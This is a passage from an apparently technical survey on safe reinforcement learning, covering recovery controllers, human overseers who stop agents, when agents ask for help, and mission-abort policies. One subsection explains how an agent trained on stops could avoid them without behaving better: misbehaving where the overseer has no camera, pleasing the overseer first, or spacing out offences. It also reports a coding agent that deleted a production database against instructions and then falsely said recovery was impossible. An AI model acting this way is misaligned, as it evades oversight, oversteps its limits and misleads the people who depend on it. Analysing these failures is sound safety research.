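Recovery RL also changes the training data. When the recovery policy acts, the program stores the task policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery action. Otherwise the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe action, because the data would never include what follows from proposing it. This effectively treats the recovery policy as part of the environment.

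### Learning from steps the backup controlled

Recovery RL, like Leave No Trace, learns off-policy. Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for walking robots, instead assume that the policy being updated chose the recorded actions. *SafeExplorer* adapts PPO to robots with a recovery policy. That policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region of body heights and tilts, and hands back control once the robot returns.

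A policy-gradient update makes each recorded action more or less likely according to the return that followed. Suppose the task policy steps forward 90% of the time and back 10% of the time outside the safe region, but the recovery policy always steps back. If the return is 10, a naive update raises the task policy's preference for stepping back in proportion to $(1 - 0.1) \times 10 = 9$. The correct change is 0, because the robot would have stepped back regardless of the task policy's preferences. Practical algorithms first subtract an estimate of the expected return, but this removes the error here only if the estimate is accurate.

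Importance sampling, the usual remedy, weights each recorded action by its probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the controller that took it. The ratio is undefined for a recovery policy that always picks one exact action from a continuous range. SafeExplorer's correction instead leaves the recovery steps out of part of the formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(\tau) \sum_{t \in I} g_t \Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

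Here $I$ is the set of steps at which the task policy $\pi_\theta$ acts, $g_t$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the action at step $t$ more likely, $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode $\tau$, and $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return when the two controllers share the robot. The probability of an episode is the product of the transition probabilities and both controllers' action probabilities. Only the task policy's action probabilities depend on its parameters $\theta$, so only they appear in the derivative. The return $r(\tau)$ still includes rewards from during and after a recovery, so the task policy learns which of its earlier actions led out of the safe region.

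The proof covers only switches that depend on the state alone. In SAILR, the proposed action triggers the switch, so changing the policy also changes how often the backup acts. SAILR avoids the bias by ending the learner's record at the switch, so the record contains only actions the task policy chose. *SafeExplorer* nevertheless lists SAILR among the methods that leave the bias uncorrected. Because the record ends at the switch, the learner gets nothing from the rest of the episode.

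*SafeExplorer* also attributes bias in PPO to Recovery RL's relabelling. However, if the state alone triggers the switch, the proposed action has no effect on the outcome, so its contributions should average to zero and mostly add noise.

The full method also calculates the value of a recovery directly when its outcome isn't random. A recovery of $k$ steps earns no reward in training, so a successful one is worth $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state where the task policy resumes. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, recoveries lasted 159 steps on average, and $0.99^{159}$ is about 0.2. Training therefore strongly favors avoiding the need for rescue, even without an explicit penalty. The method also trains the task policy to imitate only the recovery actions from successful recoveries.

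### Results on Ant and Go1

The tests compared SafeExplorer with PPO, two constrained methods and a version of PPO that used Recovery RL's relabelling. All tests ran in simulation, on Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Final reward, Ant | Falls in training, Ant | Falls in training, Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
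| PPO without a backup | 259 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with relabelled recovery data | 76 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 1,153 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 1,530 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 | 830 |

On Ant, CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. SafeExplorer's policy could also walk there with the recovery policy switched off, earning a reward of 3,124. On Go1, the recovery policy still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training.

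The correction matters most in combination with imitation. Removing it from a version that also imitated successful recoveries cut the final reward from 2,866 to 395 on Ant and from 5,049 to 86 on Go1, where falls rose from 626 to 102,435. But the correction isn't enough by itself. With the calculated recovery value and no imitation, Ant fell 35,481 times, almost as often as with no backup. Another uncorrected version, with neither imitation nor the calculated value, earned more on Go1 than the full method (6,004 against 5,509) but fell 3.4 times as often.

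These counts leave out the falls needed to train the recovery policies, which were 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. Including them reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. If 40 training runs share one recovery policy, the advantage rises to 29-fold on Ant and 18-fold on Go1. A designer who already has a recovery controller, or can train one in simulation, therefore benefits much more than one who must train it on the real machine.

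### When the backup is unsafe too

Switching to a backup controller is an abort whose payoff $G(s)$ depends on how well the backup performs from state $s$. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 20 for staying upright and −10 for falling. If the task policy has a 60% chance of keeping it upright, continuing is worth 8. Early in a stumble, a backup that succeeds 95% of the time is worth 18.5, so the robot should switch. A moment later, the same backup may succeed only 40% of the time. Switching is then worth 2, so the robot should continue with the task policy.

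SAILR requires the backup to be safe only from the starting state, and it uses a relative test to avoid intervening where the backup no longer helps. The method still depends on knowing where the backup stops helping. When the point robot's model had the wrong mass and only actual failures counted as risk, violations accumulated during training and the policy got worse. Counting closeness to the boundary as partial failure, which makes the backup take over earlier, led to far fewer violations.

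SafeExplorer switches to the backup controller based only on the robot's distance from an upright pose, so with a larger safe region, the backup has to take over in more difficult states. With the region fixed at a quarter of its full size, Ant fell only 4 times but received a reward of 990. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays healthy, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so it was probably just standing still. With the region fixed at full size, it fell 25,700 times and received a reward of 469. The standard method starts with a small region and enlarges it during training, which gave the 866 falls and reward of 2,698 in the table.

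The task policy also influences which states the recovery policy handles. In one Ant run with the full method, the recovery policy succeeded from 91.3% of the states where it took over. In a run without imitation of successful recoveries, the same recovery policy succeeded from only 70.4%, and the robot needed it about twice as often. Imitation apparently steered the robot towards states where the recovery policy works.

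A bad enough backup controller is worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO had without a backup, and the robot didn't learn the task. *SafeExplorer* recommends testing a recovery policy before any task training begins, by measuring how often it saves the robot from states, collected around the intended switching point, in which the robot would otherwise fall. This was a better guide to the failures than the policy's return in its own training, which didn't predict them.

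## Human overseers: being stopped and asking for help

When the fallback is a person instead of a backup controller, either side may start the handoff. A passenger may take the wheel because the ride has become uncomfortable, or the car may ask the passenger to take over. If the person decides, the agent has to infer what makes the person intervene. If the agent decides, it has to judge whether the person would do enough better to justify the interruption.

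### Stops that follow accumulated mistakes

People rarely stop a machine at a fixed limit. A passenger may put up with one hard brake and object to the third. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination MDP. Each action has a cost $c(s,a)$ to the overseer, which the agent never observes. At step $h$, the overseer ends the episode with probability

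$$\rho\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t) - b\right), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $b$ sets how tolerant the overseer is. After a stop, the agent earns nothing more. With $b = 4$ and no further costs, the agent's record affects its prospects as follows:

| Accumulated cost | Chance of a stop at each step | Expected steps until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 8.4 |
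| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 1.1 |

A first mistake with a cost of 2 shortens the expected run by about 47 steps, and a second one by only about 6. An agent with a bad record therefore has less to lose from another mistake. Costs can also be negative, so that good behaviour offsets earlier mistakes.

The chance of a stop depends on the whole episode so far, so the current state isn't enough to plan with. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that adding the accumulated cost to the state is enough, much as a constrained agent needs to know its remaining budget. But the agent doesn't know the costs, so it has to estimate the total.

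### Learning from the steps without a stop

An overseer who lets the agent continue also gives it information about costs. Suppose the agent wants to know whether hard braking has a cost of 0 or 2, again with $b = 4$. It brakes hard once, and the overseer doesn't stop it at that step or the next nine. The probability of ten steps without a stop is $0.982^{10}$, or about 83%, if the cost is 0, and $0.881^{10}$, or about 28%, if the cost is 2. Seeing those ten steps should therefore make the agent about triple its odds that the cost is 0 rather than 2.

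Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the costs by maximum likelihood. Each step without a stop adds $\log(1-\rho)$ to the score of a candidate cost function, and each stop adds $\log \rho$. They prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. If the overseer gave only one verdict per episode, the agent would find it much harder to tell which action led to the verdict.

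Learning is slow where the logistic curve is flat. Raising the accumulated cost from 2 to 4 adds 38 percentage points to the chance of a stop, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds less than 2, so the agent learns little from stops about an action that comes after many bad ones. The bound on the agent's total loss during learning, compared with the best policy, grows with the square root of the number of episodes and with a factor $\kappa$, which is large when the curve is nearly flat anywhere the agent may go.

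### A discount that depends on the record

The practical method, TermPG, trains three neural networks to predict the costs from recorded stops and non-stops. It adds up the lowest of the three predictions at each step, so that the agent doesn't shun unfamiliar actions merely because one network rates them badly. The policy receives this total, $C$, as part of its state. The total also sets the discount factor:

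$$Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + \big(1-\rho(C-b)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a',C')\big]$$

Here $C'$ is the total after the next action. The factor is the probability that the overseer lets the agent continue. In the example, this probability is 0.98 for a clean record and 0.5 after a cost of 4. A constant discount factor would be the same for both records.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on Backseat Driver, a game in which a car earns reward by overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, the simulated passenger dislikes coins, and the car learns this only from being stopped. In another, five people marked stretches of "continual discomfort" in recorded drives, and a model trained on 512 of their stops simulated the passenger. The other tests used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with hidden penalties for behaviour such as keeping the paddle at the side of the screen in Breakout.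 The table gives average reward over five training runs. "PG" is a standard policy-gradient method.

| Method | Coins | Human stops | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| PG with memory of the episode | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| PG with a penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
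| TermPG with a penalty for predicted costs | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| TermPG without the cost-dependent discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Much of the gain comes from the discount. Without it, TermPG did worse than the simple stop penalty on three of the six tasks and no better on two others. The policy with memory had enough information to work out its record, but learned little from it. On human stops, TermPG's lead over the stop penalty (8.3 against 7.4) was smaller than the spread between training runs. Adding a penalty for predicted costs raised the score there to 11.8 but hurt performance in Breakout.

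TermPG assumes that the overseer forgets costs after a fixed number of steps. Halving or doubling that number in the learner, without changing the simulated overseer, made little difference in most tests. TermPG also assumes that costs add up, which is harder to check because the human data came from people judging recordings rather than from passengers in a moving car.

### Taking over for a fixed number of steps

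A person who takes the wheel usually gives it back. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, change the model so that a takeover has a cost $c$ and lasts $h$ steps, after which the agent resumes. The agent has finished training, and both its policy and the person's are fixed. Taking over in state $s$ is then worth

$$-c + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^h V(s_h)\right]$$

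The person should take over when the value of a takeover exceeds the value of letting the agent act for one more step and then deciding again. A takeover works like a sub-skill in the options framework, because the attempt continues afterwards. If the agent needs help for two steps and a takeover lasts ten, the takeover's value also depends on how well the person drives during the other eight.

A person can't apply this rule without knowing how the agent will behave. Menkes and colleagues therefore show people a few recorded episodes before they supervise. A search program chooses the episodes from which a simple classifier can best predict the agent's actions elsewhere. They tested this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but always accelerated or always braked in the leftmost lane. Among 160 participants, those who watched well-chosen episodes were better at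 identifying the situations that needed a takeover than those who watched poorly chosen ones ($p = 0.02$). No participant took control of the car, and every group watched episodes, so the study doesn't show how much the recordings help in live supervision.

### Avoiding the stop without behaving better

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are "aligned" goals, because a longer episode yields more reward. But the overseer's goal is to prevent bad actions, and the agent gains from anything that prevents stops. Suppose an agent expects 100 in future reward, and a shortcut carries a 10% chance that the overseer stops it, which reduces its expected reward by 10. The agent can avoid that risk by taking a safer route, which lowers its reward by 5, or by taking the shortcut where the overseer has no camera, which lowers it by 2. The agent does best to take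 the shortcut out of sight.

Better cost estimates don't solve this problem. The function $c$ measures what provokes the overseer, so the correct estimate for a corridor without a camera is zero, whatever damage the agent does there. If costs can be negative, an agent can also please the overseer first to offset later offences. If the overseer forgets, the agent can space out its offences. The coin experiment couldn't reveal misbehaviour out of sight, because the simulator assigned a cost to every coin the car collected.

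The agent's incentive to evade a stop equals the value it loses by being stopped, $C(s) - G(s)$ in the notation for aborts. Pronovost and colleagues kept the value of continuing in the learning target, which removes most of that incentive but also removes the agent's reason to behave better. An explicit penalty for each stop restores that reason, but it again rewards every way of avoiding the stop, including concealment. A designer can limit this problem by penalizing the bad action itself wherever sensors can detect it, so that the agent doesn't have to learn from stops alone.

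### When the agent decides to ask

If the agent may ask for help, the abort payoff is the helper's expected result $H(s)$ minus the cost $k$ of asking. The agent should hand over where

$$H(s) - k > C(s)$$

Chow's rule for classifiers compares the chance of error with a fixed penalty for refusing. When an agent asks for help, how well the helper is likely to do also varies, because the helper takes over whatever situation the agent has created.

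Consider an agent moving a company's records to a new database. It has made a copy that it believes is intact with probability 0.7, and its next step deletes the original. A successful move is worth 10, and asking an engineer has a cost of 1. Before the deletion, the engineer would succeed 95% of the time, so asking is worth 8.5. If the copy turns out to be intact, the agent will certainly finish the move. If it is corrupt, the agent can do nothing, and the engineer can rescue the records 5% of the time, or 90% of the time if there is a backup that only the engineer can restore. The table gives the value of asking, $H(s) - k - C(s)$:

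| | Before deletion | After deletion, copy intact | After deletion, copy corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | +1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Engineer can restore a backup | −0.9 | −1 | +8 |

Without a backup, the agent should ask the engineer for help before it deletes anything. Asking afterwards wastes the engineer's time even when the agent is certain to fail, because the engineer is almost certain to fail too. Deferring tends to become less useful after irreversible steps because they usually ruin the helper's chances along with the agent's. With a backup, the engineer can still restore the data, so the agent can go ahead alone and ask only if the copy is corrupt, just as a robot can request a reset after knocking a mug off a table.

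An agent that waits until it is very uncertain will therefore often ask too late. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how language-model agents estimate their own reliability, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that the key quantity is how much intervening now would change the outcome. They call this the intervention advantage. A high chance of failure is a poor substitute for it, as the example of the corrupt copy without a backup shows.

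The rule also depends on the agent correctly judging how likely the helper is to succeed. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. In the second row of the table, an agent that wrongly judges recovery impossible puts the value of asking at −1 instead of +8, and gives up on records that the engineer could restore.

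### Learning when to ask a mentor

Unlike the database agent, which knew every probability it needed, an agent that has to learn them by trial will delete some records along the way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when a mentor can replace this trial and error. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff $\mu_t$ of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

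The aim is for two quantities to approach zero as $T$ grows: the total regret and the share of rounds with a query. The agent can't achieve this unless what it learns about one input carries over to others. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar input $x'$ is nearly as safe as using the right action for $x$:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

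Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant.

Even with this assumption, the aim is impossible in general. If the share of queries goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections, and in each section one of two actions is correct. The agent learns nothing about one section from a query in another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and $L = 1$, for example, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and in those the agent can only guess. Each wrong guess has an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is about $e^{-11.25}$, or roughly 1 in 77,000.

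The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, for an adversary who picks each input after seeing the agent's earlier choices. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and query rate go to zero if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated on any small region.

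The algorithm follows a standard learning method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses occasional random queries to reduce the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. The agent also queries the mentor when it proposes an action and the current input is far from every earlier queried input where the mentor took that action. By local generalisation, this limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Both parts are necessary because the impossibility proof shows that many tiny risks can add up to near-certain disaster.

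### Irreversible dynamics without resets

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it has no other goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a Markov decision process in which the agent must also earn reward, some states can't be left, and nobody resets the environment. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that tries one to find out may never get to use what it learned.

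Regret here is the difference between a mentor's expected total reward and the agent's, when both start in the same state and follow separate paths. If the agent takes a wrong action, every later step on which the mentor would have been better off adds to its regret. Many earlier guarantees compared the two only on the states the agent reached, so an agent stuck in a bad state could count as doing as well as possible.

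Plaut and colleagues make the same assumptions about the mentor's policy class and apply local generalisation to the transitions, so that using the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to a similar distribution over next states. They prove that the agent's average regret per step and its query rate both go to zero, even with infinitely many states. This connects to the earlier result because a bad transition can be treated as a small catastrophe. The agent can lose at most the reward of the remaining steps from each one, so if the total risk shrinks towards zero, the total loss grows more slowly than $T$.

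The guarantee takes effect slowly because the query rate falls only in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of values describing each state. Ignoring constants, the rate after a million steps is 3% if $n$ is 1 but 53% if $n$ is 10. The agent learns only from queries in this model, so it has to ask about every region of a space whose size grows exponentially with $n$. It also needs an exact measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones, which no existing detector of unfamiliar inputs reliably provides. The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor, so it may be careless if the mentor is.

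### A helper with a queue

Plaut and colleagues count queries but don't assign them a cost. In practice, one more question may be almost no burden when the helper is idle and a large one when ten others are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers a stream of questions and may send any of them to a pool of experts. Every wrong answer the system returns has a cost $c_e$, each deferral has a cost $c_{\text{exp}}$, and each question in the queue has a cost $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right and that questions arrive independently of one another.

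The best policy defers a question if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the extra waiting it will cause. That cost depends on the backlog. In their experiments, $c_e$ is 1, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.25, $c_{\text{hold}}$ is 0.03, and the experts finish one question in a given round with probability 0.35. In the last round, the formula gives these cut-offs:

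| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

Whether an agent should send a question to an expert depends on the queue of questions waiting for experts, as well as on the agent's chance of answering wrongly. An agent that can't observe the queue can't apply this rule. On medical exam questions, ignoring the queue made no difference when experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but it led to worse results when they worked more slowly.

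The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, which it can do only from deferred questions that have been through the queue. If a few lucky labels make a level look reliable, the system stops deferring at that level and gets no further labels to correct the mistake. Premature aborting sustains itself in the same way. Saketos and colleagues avoid the problem in deferral by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so the system defers more while data are scarce. They prove that the extra loss from learning grows at most with the square root of the number of questions, up to logarithmic factors, and only logarithmically if no confidence level is too close to a cut-off.

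Their experiments also show why the labels are useful. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On the medical questions, even when all 20 agreed, two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated this share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method.

### Errors that come in clusters

The value of a person's attention also depends on recent errors. In Yan and colleagues' model, either a person directs a project with AI assistance or an AI agent runs it alone. Errors follow a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. For example, a coding agent might misread a test, edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result. The supervisor chooses how carefully to check the work and how urgently to switch between the two modes. The supervisor may therefore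 need to treat two projects of equal quality differently if one has just had a run of errors.

The model assumes that the supervisor notices every error at once and that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another. There is some evidence that errors cluster. In records of coding agents, a model that included past errors predicted the timing of later ones better than a model without them, though the test data contained only 52 errors. The results on supervision come from a simulation. A learned policy scored −93.6 when it started in autonomous mode, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When it started under human direction, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge.

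When the project started in autonomous mode, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered further errors at half the standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength and 73.6% at 1.5 times that strength. The cost of the person's time mattered just as much, and raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard level reduced human control from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher cost per switch made both modes last longer, so whether the person should be in control also depended on which mode was already active.

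### Several agents and one person

A person who oversees several agents must divide their attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give each agent a task with one missing piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for this information or do other work on the task. It can also submit a question and keep working while it waits. In each period, the person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the chances of a successful search are known.

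An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner, because a search would delay that work, while a person can answer as the work goes on. An agent with nothing else to do can search before bothering anyone. In one of the paper's examples, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when one unit of work is added, even though a search would be just as likely to succeed.

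Which question the person should answer first can depend on the other questions waiting. Suppose the person is always available and three agents need help. Task A is urgent, and a search would probably settle it. Task B is less urgent, and a search would probably fail. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can settle it. If only A and B are waiting, answering A first is slightly better, with an expected total loss of 6.10 against 6.14. If C is also waiting, answering B first is better, at 7.36 against 7.65, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A score calculated from each task separately would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would give the wrong order in one of them.

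Wang and colleagues therefore calculate, for each pair of tasks, the extra cost of sharing one person instead of having one each. If both tasks are waiting only for the person, this extra cost is the delay cost of the less urgent task divided by $a$. With delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and a person who is available half the time ($a = 0.5$), it is 2. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy based on these pairwise costs came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. A policy that valued each task as if it had its own person tended to ask too often and search too little.

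## Aborting when the state or the dynamics are uncertain

An agent must estimate the value of both aborting and continuing to compare them. But a drone may be unable to determine whether its motor is damaged, and a robot trained on demonstrations in one building may not have learned how to behave in another. In such cases, the abort rule has to depend on something the agent can still measure.

### Estimating whether a machine is defective

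Reliability engineers study when the risk of machine failure justifies abandoning a mission. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) models a machine that is healthy, defective or failed and never gets better during a mission. The operator sees a failure immediately but can't tell whether a running machine is healthy or defective. At regular intervals, a sensor gives an imperfect signal, such as a green or red light, and the operator then continues or aborts. An abort starts a rescue, such as the flight home, during which the machine can still fail. An unfinished mission costs $C_m$, and losing the machine adds $C_s$.

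The operator can keep a belief state $b$, which gives the probability of each hidden condition in light of all the signals so far. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It becomes an ordinary one if the belief takes the place of the state, so the usual abort rule applies:

$$G(b) = -C_m - C_s F_w(b), \qquad C(b) = -(C_m + C_s)F_\delta(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(G(b'), C(b'))\big]$$

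Here $F_t(b)$ is the probability that the machine fails within time $t$, $w$ is the length of the rescue, $\delta$ is the time between signals, and $b'$ is the belief after the next signal. A failed machine contributes 0 to the expectation, because the first term already includes the cost of failure.

In the paper's case study, based on a drone's speed and turning rates, a healthy drone shows a red light for 26.3% of signals and a defective one for 89.9%. An operator who aborted at the first red light would therefore abandon nearly every long mission, even with a healthy drone.

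Suppose that in each period a healthy drone becomes defective with probability 0.04 and a defective one fails with probability 0.1. The operator starts with a 10% belief that the drone is defective. By the next signal, the drone is healthy with probability $0.9 \times 0.96 = 0.864$ and defective with probability $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.126$. The remaining 0.01 is the chance of a failure, which the operator would have noticed. If the light is red, Bayes' rule gives

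$$b_1 = \frac{0.126 \times 0.899}{0.126 \times 0.899 + 0.864 \times 0.263} = \frac{0.113}{0.341} \approx 0.33$$

Repeating the first step from this belief gives 0.641 for healthy and 0.326 for defective just before the second signal. The second light then leads to very different beliefs:

| Second light | Weight on healthy | Weight on defective | New belief in a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.641 × 0.263 = 0.168 | 0.326 × 0.899 = 0.293 | 64% |
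| Green | 0.641 × 0.737 = 0.472 | 0.326 × 0.101 = 0.033 | 7% |

One green light more than cancels a red one, because a defective drone rarely shows green. With an abort threshold of 50%, the operator would abort after two red lights and continue after a red and a green.

### Deterioration in stages

This calculation assumes that a defective drone is equally likely to fail in every period. Real defects usually get worse, so the risk also depends on how long the drone has been defective, which the operator doesn't know either. A belief over three conditions doesn't include this duration, and the exact problem is intractable when the risk depends on it.

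Sun, Hu and Ye approximate it by dividing the healthy and defective periods into many hidden stages. The time in each stage is exponential, so the chance of leaving it doesn't depend on how long the machine has been there. Mixtures of sums of such times, called Erlang mixtures, can approximate any distribution of positive times. The operator then tracks a belief over stages, so the problem is again a POMDP. They prove that as the stages become shorter and more numerous, the abort decisions and the expected cost converge to the optimal ones.

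With constant failure rates, the best policy early in the mission is a control limit, which means aborting if the belief in a defect is above a threshold. This threshold can change from one signal to the next. With many stages, the threshold applies to the distance between the current belief and certainty that the machine is in the worst stage, and the threshold also depends on how the belief is spread over the other stages. At each point in time, the beliefs at which aborting is right form a convex set. The paper's algorithm uses this property to skip unnecessary calculations, cutting the average computing time from 63.45 hours to 5.75. The policy is computed before the mission, so the drone can apply it in real time.

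### Why aborting stops being worthwhile

Late in the mission, the operator should continue whatever the signals. Aborting gives up the mission for certain, while finishing adds only a little more time in which the machine can fail. Let $r$ be the time left in the mission, $w$ the flight home from either point, and $S(t)$ the probability that the drone survives for time $t$. Finishing is better than aborting if

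$$C_s\big[S(w) - S(r+w)\big] < C_m\, S(r+w)$$

The left side is the expected loss from flying longer, and the right side is the cost of an unfinished mission times the chance of avoiding it. Suppose the two costs are equal and a defective drone has a 2% chance of failing each minute. The condition then reduces to $0.98^r > 0.5$, which holds for the last 34 minutes. During that time, the operator should finish the mission even if the drone is certainly defective, and a drone that might be healthy is more likely to survive.

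This is the hypermetropic comparison of aborting now with never aborting. It can err only by aborting too early, so the comparison is enough to rule out late aborts. Sun, Hu and Ye use it to prove that a cut-off time exists when the failure rate of a defective machine never falls. Their proof has to cover the worst possible belief. With the case study's numbers for gradual wear, a drone in the last stage of deterioration would fail after 7.5 minutes on average, so the guaranteed window is only about five minutes.

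The theorem also allows for a middle period in which the operator should abort if a defect is moderately likely but continue if it is certain. According to the paper, this is because a badly worn machine would probably fail during the rescue anyway. In the single-mission model, however, a drone that crashes on the way home has also failed its mission, so a dangerous flight home lowers the value of finishing too. With constant failure rates, the middle period never occurs, because if finishing is better than aborting for a drone that is certainly defective, it is also better for one that might be healthy.

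The explanation works if the mission counts as a success once the parcel is delivered, before the drone flies home. Suppose a drone worth 2,000 is five minutes from delivering a parcel worth 100, and the flight home takes 25 minutes whether it turns back now or delivers first. A healthy drone never fails, a worn one fails at a rate of 0.02 per minute, and a badly worn one fails at a rate of 0.2 per minute.

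| Condition | Abort now | Deliver, then fly home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2,000 | 2,100 | Deliver |
| Worn | 1,213 | 1,188 | Abort |
| Badly worn | 13 | 42 | Deliver |

The badly worn drone is almost certainly lost, so the operator may as well use it to deliver the parcel. If the delivery counted only once the drone got home, delivering would be worth 5 in the last row and aborting would be better.

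The case study simulated a drone that inspects power lines on a 160-minute mission and is never more than 25 minutes from home. Both costs were 2,000. Sun, Hu and Ye made failures more common than in reality so that they could compare the policies. The table gives the average cost per mission if defects lead to failure through gradual wear, and if they lead to a mixture of fast and slow failures.

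| Abort rule | Gradual wear | Fast and slow failures |
|---|---|---|
| Enough red lights in a short period | 1,063 | 1,293 |
| Predicted remaining life too short | 1,090 | 1,249 |
| Belief over three conditions | 1,063 | 1,295 |
| Belief over many stages | 1,013 | 1,116 |

With gradual wear, the cost of counting red lights was only 5% higher than that of the full method, so a designer might reasonably prefer the simpler rule. With the mixture, the cost of every simpler rule was at least 12% higher. The simulation favoured the full method somewhat, because the simulated drones failed and gave signals with exactly the probabilities the policy assumed.

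### Imitating an expert in a changed environment

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an agent that imitates an expert without knowing how its environment behaves. The transitions may differ in any way between the training and test environments. The agent has recordings of the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only of the expert's states from the test environment. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where good drivers went but not how they used the wheel and pedals.

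The agent learns a policy $\pi$ and a stopping rule, which sets the stopping time $\tau$. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, it has to meet two requirements:

- completeness: in the training environment, it stops in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes;
- soundness: in the test environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

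Stopping has zero cost in this model, and each step has a cost of zero or more, so an agent that always stopped at once would be perfectly sound. Similarly, an agent that gets −1 per step does best to quit immediately. In the notation for aborts, $G(s)$ is 0 everywhere and $C(s)$ is never above 0. The completeness requirement keeps the agent from always stopping at once, so a cap on the stopping rate in training replaces an abort payoff.

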